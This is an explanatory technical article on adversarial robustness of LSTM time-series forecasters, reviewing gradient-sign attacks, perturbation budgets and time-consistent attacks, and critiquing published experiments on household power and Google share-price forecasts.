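# Adversarial robustness of LSTM time-series forecasters, and what carries over to financial prices

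## LSTM forecasters, adversarial perturbations and the nature of price data

Time-series forecasting means predicting the next values of a quantity, such as electricity demand, air temperature or a share price, from its past values. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), long used for this task, is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Like other neural networks, an LSTM can fail badly when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input, called an adversarial perturbation. A model's adversarial robustness is how accurate its output stays despite such changes.

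Much of the theory of adversarial robustness comes from image classifiers, where a change too faint to notice can change the predicted label. A forecaster differs from a classifier because it outputs a number, its inputs overlap in time, and the correct value is not yet known when the attack happens. With prices, the damage from an attack can also be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors, because even an undisturbed LSTM predicts prices only slightly better than chance.

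### From a series to a forecast

Training begins by cutting one long series into short examples. Each example pairs an input window of L consecutive values with the next H values, and the window then slides forward by one step. A series of length T yields N = T − L − H + 1 pairs, in the notation of *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026). For example, 1,000 daily values with a 60-day window and a one-day horizon yield 940 pairs. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so a single day's value can appear in as many as 60 windows. An attacker who alters each window separately may give that day 60 different values, but a real data feed could carry only one.

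The LSTM processes each window one step at a time. At step t it combines the new input xₜ with two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state hₜ₋₁ (the network's running output) and the cell state cₜ₋₁ (its memory). The update below follows Sitaula and Opitz (2026), *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, with simpler notation.

| Part | Update | What it controls |
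|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | how much old memory stays |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | how much new content enters |
| Candidate content | c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c) | what the new content is |
| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | the updated memory |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | how much memory shows in the output |
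| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | the output of the step |

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights W and U and the offsets b. Suppose one entry of the memory is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4. The new memory is then 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate stays at 0, the memory doesn't change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this case to explain the design. After the last step of the window, a linear layer turns the final hidden state into the forecast, ŷ = w·h + b.

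The original LSTM had no forget gate, so on a continuous stream its stored values tended to grow until the cell stopped working as a memory, according to the tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019). Later versions added one. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation were the most critical parts.

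To fit the weights, a training program unrolls the network over the whole window and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation gives the input gradient, which is how the error would respond to a small change in each input. An attacker needs the input gradient because it shows which past values to alter and in which direction.

### Measuring a forecast

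The usual measure of size is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ the forecast, and the result is in the same units as the series. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Traders often care more about directional accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts whether the price rises or falls. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) counts a forecast as correct when "ŷₜ ≥ yₜ₋₁" and "yₜ ≥ yₜ₋₁" are both true or both false. The two measures can disagree, so an attack can greatly worsen one while barely changing the other. If a share goes from $100 to $101, a forecast of $99.90 is off by only $1.10 but gets the direction wrong, while a forecast of $105 is off by $4 but gets the direction right.

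Directional accuracy means little without a baseline. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports 97.6% directional accuracy at a one-year horizon, but most of the stocks rose over most of the years in the sample. A rule that always predicts a rise matched or beat the model at every horizon, including 30 days, where the model scored 57.0%.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

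In its common form, an attack on a forecaster f is a constrained maximisation. Given a window x and the true future y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise Loss( f(x + δ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss is typically the squared error. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Classification research often reverses the problem and seeks the smallest change that alters the label. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, applied that formulation to forecasting and added a cap on the size of the change. The formulation means little without the cap, since nearly any change to the input moves a numerical output slightly. According to *Fre-CW* (2025), an attack on a forecaster has to limit the size of the perturbation directly because a forecaster lacks the decision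 boundary that gives an attacker on a classifier a natural stopping point.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Most work uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and some attacks are measured by the number of values they alter. These measures are not interchangeable. For example, an L∞ budget of 0.1 on a 60-value window lets the attacker change all 60 values by 0.1, and that perturbation has an L2 size of about 0.77.

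The budget's units matter just as much, and papers are often careless with them. Forecasters usually take scaled inputs. Suppose a share traded between $50 and $200 in the training data, and the program scales that range to 0 to 1. A budget of 0.01 is then $1.50, which is 3% of the lowest price and 0.75% of the highest. A budget can also be based on the risk of detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) allows any perturbation that does not raise a detector's alarm rate, and calls such attacks stealthy.

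The maximisation above describes an untargeted attack, which only pushes the forecast away from the truth. A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a value y* that the attacker chooses, by minimising the distance between f(x + δ) and y* within the same budget. An attacker with money at stake would naturally choose a targeted attack, because a wrong forecast is useful to them only if the error is in a profitable direction.

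Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published the first attacks on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). They made an LSTM misclassify the sentiment of all 2,000 film reviews in its training set by changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71. They also altered the output of a second recurrent network that mapped one synthetic sequence to another, a task much closer to forecasting.

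### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* assumes an attacker with this access and more, on the grounds that a defence should hold against the worst case. A black-box attacker has no such access and must either query the model and observe its outputs or train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it and apply the result to the target. The second approach, a transfer attack, works to the extent that the two models share the same weaknesses.

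*INTARG* (2026) observes that most robustness studies of forecasters assume the attacker has access to the full history, and that many attacks alter the entire input sequence. It proposes a streaming attacker who has only a limited buffer of recent values and picks the moments worth attacking.

The strangest assumption is that the attacker knows y, the future values that the model is trying to predict, which appear in the objective above. Su and colleagues use y in their loss, as is common, because researchers have it in their test data, but a real attacker would have to know it in advance. Suppose the clean forecast misses by e, and the attacker can shift it by Δ in either direction. An attacker who knows y always pushes the forecast away from the truth, so the squared error becomes (|e| + Δ)². An attacker who doesn't know y pushes it away from the truth only half the time, so the squared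 error averages e² + Δ². If Δ is a tenth of |e|, the attack raises the squared error by 21% with knowledge of y and by an average of 1% without it.

The gap depends on how predictable the series is. Where a model forecasts well, e is small relative to Δ and foresight adds little. With daily share prices, nearly the whole move is forecast error, so foresight accounts for almost all the measured damage. Foresight here means knowing whether the outcome will land above or below the forecast. For a model that predicts almost no change, that is close to knowing whether the price will go up or down, and someone who knew that could trade on it directly, with little need to attack a model.

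One remedy is to replace y with the model's own clean forecast, as *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) does for attackers who cannot obtain the true values. The attack then measures how far the forecast moves rather than how large its error becomes. At the unperturbed input, the squared distance to the clean forecast and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient attack has to start from a slightly displaced point.

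### Gradient masking

White-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when it is uninformative, even if damaging perturbations exist within the budget. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a model look more robust than it is. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes several forms of it: gradients that are missing or incorrect, depend on randomness at test time, or vanish or explode. Gradients can vanish in an LSTM when a gate is close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid σ is almost flat there, so the gradient through the gate is tiny, although a somewhat larger change in the input might still flip the gate.

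The usual sign of obfuscated gradients is that a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget. This should not happen, since an attacker with full access could submit any perturbation that an outsider can find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists it with other symptoms, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applied this check to a defended image classifier, which passed because it stayed more accurate under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. Failing the check suggests obfuscated gradients but does not prove them, because a badly tuned white-box attack produces the same result.

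In image research, one check for gradient masking is whether an attack with an unlimited budget always succeeds. This check doesn't suit an LSTM forecaster with a linear output layer. Every entry of the LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast stays within a fixed band however extreme the input. An error curve that levels off at large budgets is therefore normal for such a model and is not evidence of masking.

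### What is different about prices

Researchers mostly test forecasting models on weather, traffic and electricity data, which have strong seasonal patterns and comparatively little noise. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained 16 architectures on 15 years of daily futures data and found that success on the standard benchmarks did not reliably carry over to finance. Several popular recent designs did worse than a simple linear model based on the previous value. The best risk-adjusted result came from an LSTM combined with a network that selects input features.

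A price series can enter a model as levels, the prices themselves, or as returns, the relative changes from one day to the next. The log return is rₜ = ln(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁). Levels make a forecaster look far better than it is. Sitaula and Opitz predicted the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trained each network configuration 30 times. Their best single-layer LSTM had an average RMSE of 54.06 index points between September 2021 and July 2025, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.997 with the true closes. The rule "tomorrow's close equals today's" had a lower RMSE, 53.16, and none of their linear models or networks beat it on average.

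They also describe three practices that make some published results look better: smoothing the test data before scoring, leaving out the no-change rule, and reporting only the best of many training runs. They estimate that these practices together can lower the reported RMSE from about 55 to 34. *Designing an LSTM-Based Model for Financial Asset Forecasting Using Machine Learning* (Yachou, Abahman and Hakimi, 2026), a study of Apple shares, leaves out the no-change rule and compares the LSTM only with two older methods, on a single train-test split. It reports that the LSTM explains 95% of the variance in price and predicts direction correctly 68% of the time, with an average error of 3.03%. Apple usually moves by less than that in a day, so the no-change rule would probably have been more accurate. The paper also gives the RMSE as 3.17 in its abstract and $7.03 in its results.

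If a levels model has in effect learned to repeat the last price, falsely raising that price by a dollar raises the forecast by about a dollar. An attack that increases the RMSE of such a model may show nothing about LSTMs, since it would increase the RMSE of the no-change rule in the same way.

Forecasting returns instead of prices shows how little there is to predict. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises the regularities that the mathematician Rama Cont set out in 2001. The correlation between one day's return and another's is close to zero, so a linear model can predict almost nothing about the next return from past ones. The absolute sizes of returns are correlated, and this correlation fades slowly, so turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Extreme moves are also much more common than under a normal distribution. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*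 (2025) puts Cont's full list at eleven regularities and notes that no single stochastic model is known to reproduce them all.

A fixed perturbation budget ε is hard to interpret when volatility changes, because a perturbation of the same size can be conspicuous in one month and hard to distinguish from ordinary price moves in another. A perturbation of 0.1 percentage points in a daily return is a fifth of a typical move when the market moves by 0.5% a day, but only a thirtieth when it moves by 3%.

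Walk-forward tests, in which a model trains on one period, predicts the next, and then moves forward in time, give the fairest picture of how well an LSTM can predict returns. Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, ran such a test on the members of the S&P 500 with data from 1995 to 2024. Each of the 27 rounds used three years for training and one for testing. The LSTM used the last 60 daily returns to predict whether a stock would do better or worse than the median stock the next day, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The basic model was right 50.5% of the time overall, and 52.2% of the time for the 20 stocks it was most confident about each day.

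A strategy that used that slight edge to buy ten stocks and bet against ten others each day had a Sharpe ratio of 1.26. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of that excess return. Trading costs of 0.02% each time the strategy opened or closed a position cut the ratio to 0.39 and left the average return below that of holding the market. Most of the profit came before 2009, with 2020 as the main exception.

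Smaller studies cannot always establish that the edge exists. In *Rolling Walk-Forward LSTM for Daily Stock-Return Prediction in European Defence Markets*, Spulbăr and Ene (2025) retrained a small LSTM every 20 trading days and deducted 0.1% for each round trip. Directional accuracy was 54.0% for the arms maker Rheinmetall over 626 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.1% to 57.9%. For BAE Systems it was 51.1%, with an interval from 47.3% to 54.9%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Over the full test period, the strategy earned less than buying and holding the shares, returning 154% against 159% for Rheinmetall and 39% against 65% for BAE. When clean accuracy is this close to 50%, an untargeted attack has little accuracy above chance to remove, though it may still change which trades the model triggers.

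Prices are also non-stationary, so the relations a model learns in one period can reverse in the next. Döbelt built a version of the LSTM that also learned which industries to favour, and its lessons held in one year and failed in another. For 2007 the model favoured energy shares, which had done well during the training years, and energy returned 37%. For 2003 it had learned from the collapse of technology stocks and bet heavily against them, but technology returned 54%, more than any other industry. This reversal involved no tampering with the data, but in a robustness test confined to one year of prices, it could easily be mistaken for the effect of an attack or hide the effect of a real one.

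## Gradient-sign attacks on household power and Google stock forecasts

In September 2020, Mode and Hoque published experiments attacking neural networks that forecast one household's electricity use and Google's share price. They knew of no earlier attack on deep-learning forecasters that take several input series at once. They borrowed two attacks from image research, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), and tested them on the LSTM, a simpler relative called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along the input window.

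### Three attacks that follow the gradient

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ Loss( f(x), y ) )

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero). With squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(ŷ − y) times the gradient of the forecast. So if the forecast is too high, FGSM changes the inputs to push it higher.

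A single large step works well only if the gradient at the starting point is still a good guide at distance ε. BIM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁰ = x, xᵏ⁺¹ = clip( xᵏ + α · sign( ∇ₓ Loss( f(xᵏ), y ) ) )

The clip function moves any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε to the nearest edge of that range. Each step has to start from xᵏ, the result of the previous step. In the algorithm that Mode and Hoque print, each step starts from the clean series x, so the total change could never exceed α. They set α to 0.001 and ε to 0.2, yet report that BIM did up to twice as much damage as FGSM. A change of at most 0.001 is unlikely to do that, so the printed algorithm probably contains a mistake and their program probably used the standard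 form.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general version, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack for testing image classifiers and for adversarial training:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign( ∇ₓ Loss( f(xᵏ), y ) ) )

Π moves a point to the nearest point the budget allows. Under an L∞ budget, Π is the same as the clip, so PGD differs from BIM only in that it usually starts from a random point within the budget, often several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Mode and Hoque did not use PGD. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) later used it on an LSTM and a CNN in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power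 Forecasts*, but left out the random start because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

### How the gradient reaches the oldest inputs

In an LSTM, the gradient for an old input has to pass back through every later step of the window. The memory update is cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ. If the gates stay fixed, a small change in cₜ₋₁ changes cₜ by fₜ times as much. Over many steps these factors multiply:

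∂c_T / ∂cₜ = f_T ⊙ f_T₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ₊₁

With every forget gate at 0.9, the gradient through the cell state shrinks over 60 steps to 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, of its original size. With the gates at 0.99, it shrinks only to 0.55. Some of the gradient also travels through the hidden states, which feed into the next step's gates. In a plain recurrent network, the gradient travels only through the hidden states. Sitaula and Opitz write that gradient as a repeated product of weight matrices and activation slopes, which can easily vanish or explode.

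The sign function discards differences in gradient size. Gradients of 0.002 and 1 both become +1, so FGSM moves the price from 60 days ago by as much as yesterday's. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so altering every day uses no more of the budget than altering one, but most of the changes have little effect. If the forget gates are at 0.9 and the days are otherwise alike, the latest 20 days account for 88% of the total effect, so an attacker who wanted to escape notice could leave the other 40 unchanged.

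### Why a chosen perturbation beats a random one

A linear forecaster shows where an attack gets its strength. Let the forecast be ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The gradient of the forecast is then just the list of weights w, whatever the input. To raise the forecast, FGSM adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative weight. Every term now pushes the same way, and the forecast moves by

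ε · ( |w₁| + … + |wₙ| )

No other perturbation within the budget moves it further. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε. The effects partly cancel, and the typical size of the movement (its root mean square) is

ε · √( w₁² + … + wₙ² )

which is ε times the Euclidean norm of w. With 60 weights of 1/60 each, the attack moves the forecast by ε, while random signs typically move it by 0.13 ε. The attack is about 7.7 times as strong.

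With n equal weights, the ratio is √n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its ratio is about 388. A 60-day window of daily prices and trading volumes has 120 values, so its ratio is about 11. Unequal weights reduce the ratio further. If the weights on 60 prices shrink by 10% with each day back in time, as they would with forget gates at 0.9, the ratio is about 4.4. A forecaster that repeats yesterday's price puts all its weight on one value, so the ratio is 1 and a random change moves the forecast as far as one chosen by an attacker.

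Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and they named the LSTM among the designs that are deliberately close to linear so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on piecewise-linear networks and found them less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which counts against the explanation. For an LSTM, the linear sums above are therefore a rough guide that holds best at small budgets. Comparing FGSM with BIM can reveal nonlinearity, because the two attacks end at the same perturbation on a linear forecaster. Any extra damage from BIM means that the model is not linear over the distance ε.

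### The two experiments

The power data record one household's consumption every minute from December 2006 to November 2010. Mode and Hoque converted them to hourly values and predicted the household's active power from the previous 14 hours of seven variables, including voltage and past power. They trained on the first three years and tested on the last.

The Google experiment used five years of daily data, with the first 70% for training and the last 30% for testing. The networks predicted the next day's opening price from 60 days of average prices and trading volumes. Each network had three layers. The paper's text lists 100 units per LSTM layer for power and 30 for the stock, but one of its tables lists the reverse.

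The main tests used a budget of ε = 0.2 in scaled units, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. On the power data, the LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.541 to 0.608 under FGSM (12.3%) and to 0.665 under BIM (22.9%). On the Google data, it rose from 0.77 to 0.87 under FGSM (12.9%) and to 0.98 under BIM (27.2%). BIM raised the error about twice as much as FGSM did, so these LSTMs are far from linear over a distance of 0.2.

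Two hundred steps of 0.001 add up to exactly the budget of 0.2, so an input value could change by the full 0.2 only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. This may be why BIM's altered series stayed closer to the originals, which Mode and Hoque took as a sign that the attack is harder to detect. Kurakin and colleagues had allowed slightly more steps than an image needs to reach the limit of its budget. With more steps or random restarts, BIM might have done more harm, so 27.2% is a lower limit on the damage possible within that budget of 0.2.

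Mode and Hoque also varied the budget up to about 1.4. Larger budgets made FGSM little more effective, but the damage from BIM kept growing. They must have changed BIM's step size or number of steps, since 200 steps of 0.001 can change an input by at most 0.2, but they do not report the new settings.

The individual forecasts shown as examples changed much more than the average. On the power data, BIM cut the CNN's forecast for one hour from 2.10 kW to 0.37 kW and raised another from 4.51 kW to 6.94 kW. Over the whole test period, the CNN's RMSE rose only from 0.562 to 0.708 kW. If BIM always pushed the forecast away from the true value, the root mean square shift was at most √(0.708² − 0.562²), or 0.43 kW. The two example forecasts shifted by four and nearly six times that much.

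### Perturbations from one network used on another

Mode and Hoque then tried transferred attacks. The table shows the percentage increase in RMSE under FGSM and BIM. Bold figures are for attacks on the network that supplied the gradients.

| Data | Gradients from | LSTM attacked | GRU attacked | CNN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | LSTM | **12.3 / 22.9** | 7.5 / 11.2 | 8.3 / 16.9 |
| Power | GRU | 6.6 / 11.7 | **11.0 / 21.7** | 9.2 / 16.5 |
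| Power | CNN | 10.2 / 18.7 | 10.8 / 18.1 | **19.9 / 25.9** |
| Google | LSTM | **12.9 / 27.2** | 11.1 / 16.4 | 13.1 / 18.6 |
| Google | GRU | 11.6 / 16.3 | **13.1 / 28.9** | 13.8 / 19.7 |
| Google | CNN | 16.9 / 24.1 | 16.2 / 23.4 | **16.0 / 35.2** |

On the Google data, FGSM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, more than the 12.9% from FGSM computed on the LSTM itself. The GRU shows the same pattern. FGSM's single step of 0.2 was probably too coarse to make good use of the LSTM's gradients. BIM, which followed those gradients in small steps, raised the error by 27.2%, against 24.1% for BIM perturbations from the CNN. The LSTM's gradients were therefore useful, which suggests a simpler cause than gradient masking, although stronger transferred FGSM attacks are one of its usual signs. Testing with FGSM alone can thus underestimate how vulnerable a forecaster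 is, even to an attacker without access to the model.

The CNN's perturbations transferred to the LSTM better than the GRU's did on both datasets, which is odd because the GRU is much more like an LSTM. Mode and Hoque report a single RMSE for each model and attack, with no spread across repeated training runs, so chance may partly explain this. Across Sitaula and Opitz's repeated runs of single-layer LSTMs, the standard deviation of the clean RMSE was between about 1% and 2.5% of its average. Some gaps in the table, such as 12.9% for the LSTM against 13.1% for the GRU, are too small to rank the models.

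Some of the transfer of attacks between models on stock data may have little to do with neural networks. Most price forecasters predict a higher price tomorrow when recent prices are higher. If two such models both forecast too high, raising the past prices makes both forecasts worse. Mode and Hoque's attacker knows the true opening price in advance, and so knows whether to raise or lower the past prices.

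### How large is a budget of 0.2?

Mode and Hoque do not state how they scaled their data, but their plots show normalised values between 0 and 1, which suggests they used the common method of mapping the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Google's shares traded between very roughly $500 and $1,500 in the five years before March 2020, when Mode and Hoque downloaded the prices. On that scale, an attack budget of 0.2 is about $200, or 20% of the price of a $1,000 share. If they had instead divided by a standard deviation of, say, $250, the same budget would still be $50.

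Prices normally move far less than that in a day. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) found that using the last level of the S&P 500 as the forecast gave an average error of 0.64%, and Sitaula and Opitz found 0.82% for 2021 to 2025. A single share usually moves more than an index does. If Google typically moves by 1% a day, $200 is 20 times the typical move for a $1,000 share. The attacker may also change the price on all 60 days by $200.

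Image researchers have used budgets of this size, but their reason does not apply to prices. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits because the pixels are practically either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. For colour photographs they used only 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Share prices have no gap between possible values like the one between ink and no ink. The Google test prices in Mode and Hoque's plots lie between about 0.45 and 0.90, so a change of 0.2 is nearly half of their range.

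A trader would probably also have questioned the attacked forecasts, because they implied a large overnight jump in price. On day 11 of the Google test, FGSM raised the CNN's forecast from 0.781 to 0.864, and BIM raised it to 0.975. Mode and Hoque describe these as increases of 10.6% and 24.8%, but those are percentages of a scaled price, where 0 stands for $500 and 1 for $1,500. In dollars, the forecast rises from $1,281 to $1,364 (6.5%) under FGSM and to $1,475 (15.1%) under BIM.

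The units of the Google errors are unclear too. In the plots, both the real prices and the clean forecasts stay between about 0.45 and 0.90. They can't differ by more than 0.45, so the LSTM's clean RMSE of 0.77 must be in a different unit. The percentage increases don't depend on the unit, but they don't measure how good the forecasts were before the attack.

### Random noise and the repeat-yesterday forecast

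A robustness test should include random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate the effect of choosing the perturbation from the effect of its size. Mode and Hoque did not run this control. Kurakin and colleagues point out that image classifiers misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger, but the ratios above suggest a smaller gap for short price windows. Later forecasting studies include the control. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* added Gaussian noise of the same intensity and found that its attack did much more damage. Heinrich and colleagues scaled random noise to the desired budget and used it as a baseline alongside PGD.

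Mode and Hoque also left out the no-change rule, which uses yesterday's price as the forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes this rule as the best possible forecast for a pure random walk. The rule is also useful for judging an attack, because changing yesterday's price by ε changes the forecast by exactly ε.

Suppose this forecast has a mean absolute error of $10 and an RMSE of $14. An attacker who knows the next price always shifts the forecast ε dollars further from it, which raises the RMSE to √(14² + 2 × 10 × ε + ε²). If the direction of the shift is random, the RMSE is √(14² + ε²).

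| Budget in dollars | Budget on the $500–$1,500 scale | RMSE under attack | RMSE under random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.001 | $14.7 (+5%) | $14.0 (+0.3%) |
| $10 | 0.01 | $22.3 (+59%) | $17.2 (+23%) |
| $200 | 0.2 | $210 (+1,400%) | $200 (+1,330%) |

At $200, random noise does almost as much harm as the attack, because the change is so large that its direction hardly matters. The lack of a noise control is therefore especially serious for the Google results. If random changes of 0.2 had raised the LSTM's error by, say, 10%, most of the damage from FGSM, both direct and transferred, would come from the size of the changes.

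FGSM raised the LSTM's error by 12.9%, and a budget of only $2.40 would raise the repeat-yesterday forecast's error by the same percentage. This comparison makes the LSTM look about 80 times as robust, probably because its clean errors were already large. A percentage increase in RMSE can make a poor forecaster look robust because the same shift is a smaller percentage of a larger error. For example, a $10 shift doubles a $10 error but adds only 10% to a $100 error.

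The task itself also requires some sensitivity. If all past prices were $10 higher, a sensible forecast of tomorrow's price would be about $10 higher too. In a linear forecaster, this means the weights add up to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is at least 1 and an attack can always move the forecast by at least ε. A rule that extends the latest trend, ŷ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, has weights of 2 and −1, so an attack can move it by 3ε. Only a movement well beyond ε would suggest a weakness that the repeat-yesterday forecast lacks. On the two days that Mode and Hoque single out, BIM moved the CNN's price forecast by 0.194 and 0.106, while the repeat-yesterday forecast would have moved by 0.2.

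The power results allow a similar comparison in kilowatts, the unit used in the plots. The real values run from about 0.5 to 5.5 kW. If the scaling covered a range of about 5 kW, a budget of 0.2 equals 1 kW, and a forecast that repeats the last hour would have moved by the full 1 kW. If BIM always pushed the LSTM's forecasts away from the true values, the LSTM's errors imply a root mean square shift of at most 0.39 kW. The LSTM was therefore probably steadier on average than a forecast that repeats the last hour, although the CNN moved by well over 1 kW in its two worst published hours.

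## Perturbations that a live data stream could carry

Like most later studies, Mode and Hoque attacked each input window separately, so a single recorded value could need several different changes at once. Su and colleagues pointed out this flaw in February 2026 and built an attack that avoids it.

### One value, three contradictory changes

In this invented example, a forecaster reads three hourly values at a time, so hour 3 is the last value of window A, the middle value of window B and the first value of window C. Each gradient is the amount a window's loss would rise if one of its values rose by one unit.

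| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Gradient, window A | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | | |
| Gradient, window B | | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | |
| Gradient, window C | | | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Sum of gradients | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Time-consistent value | 88 | 81 | 110 | 99 | 110 |

With a budget of 10% of each value, FGSM applied to each window separately raises the reading for hour 3 to 110 in window A but lowers it to 90 in windows B and C. The meter recorded that hour only once. To produce both numbers, an attacker would have to rewrite the record between one forecast and the next, and anyone who kept a copy of the readings could notice the change.

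Su and colleagues therefore allow one perturbation pₜ for each timestamp t, shared by every window that contains it. A perturbation of this kind is time-consistent. Its size may not exceed a fixed fraction of the recorded value vₜ:

|pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

To choose the direction, the attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain the timestamp:

gₜ = Σ ∂Lossᵢ / ∂vₜ, summed over every window i that contains t

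At hour 3 the gradients sum to 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the value rises to 110 in all three windows, even though a lower value would increase the losses of B and C. If the gradients stay constant, the change raises window A's loss by 5 and lowers B's by 2 and C's by 1. The total loss therefore rises by 2, compared with 8 if the value could be changed separately in each window.

The full method repeats this in small steps, recomputing the gradients each time with all the current perturbations in place. It also adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that steadies the direction. Su and colleagues' published update multiplies each step by vₜ instead of |vₜ|, so a negative value would move in the wrong direction. If their program does the same, their results understate the attack's strength on any series with negative values.

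### What the constraint costs

The attack was tested on three standard hourly datasets: ETT (readings from an electricity transformer), Electricity (power consumption) and Traffic (road occupancy). Four forecasters each took 96 values as input and predicted the next 96. SegRNN is recurrent, FreTS is a simple feed-forward network, TimesNet is convolutional, and iTransformer uses the attention mechanism of language models. The attack could change each value by up to 10%, in ten steps of 1%.

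The table shows SegRNN's mean squared error when the attacker has full access to the model. Su and colleagues made FGSM and PGD time-consistent by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes for each timestamp.

| Data | Clean | FGSM, random pick | PGD, random pick | Summed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.377 | 0.401 (+6.6%) | 0.394 (+4.7%) | 0.416 (+10.6%) |
| Electricity | 0.206 | 0.223 (+8.3%) | 0.219 (+6.1%) | 0.237 (+14.8%) |
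| Traffic | 0.694 | 0.696 (+0.3%) | 0.688 (−0.8%) | 0.722 (+4.0%) |

These are squared errors, so the rise of 10.6% on ETT is only about 5% in RMSE, the measure that Mode and Hoque used.

In a test of TimesNet on the Traffic data, FGSM raised the squared error by 86% when it perturbed each window separately. When the perturbations had to be consistent across windows, the increase was 3.8% with the random pick and 15.5% with the summed gradients. On this model and dataset, the usual kind of test therefore made FGSM look more than five times as damaging as the best attack that a single data feed could carry.

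The random pick is a weak baseline, however. Suppose the gradients point to an increase in 60 of every 100 windows containing a value and to a decrease in the other 40, and all are of equal size. A random pick then raises the value 60% of the time and lowers it 40% of the time, so its average effect is only a fifth of that of always raising it. Using the majority direction would have been a fairer adaptation of FGSM. In a separate test on SegRNN, one step with summed gradients did nearly as much damage as the full method, so most of the advantage probably comes from summing the gradients rather than from repeating the steps.

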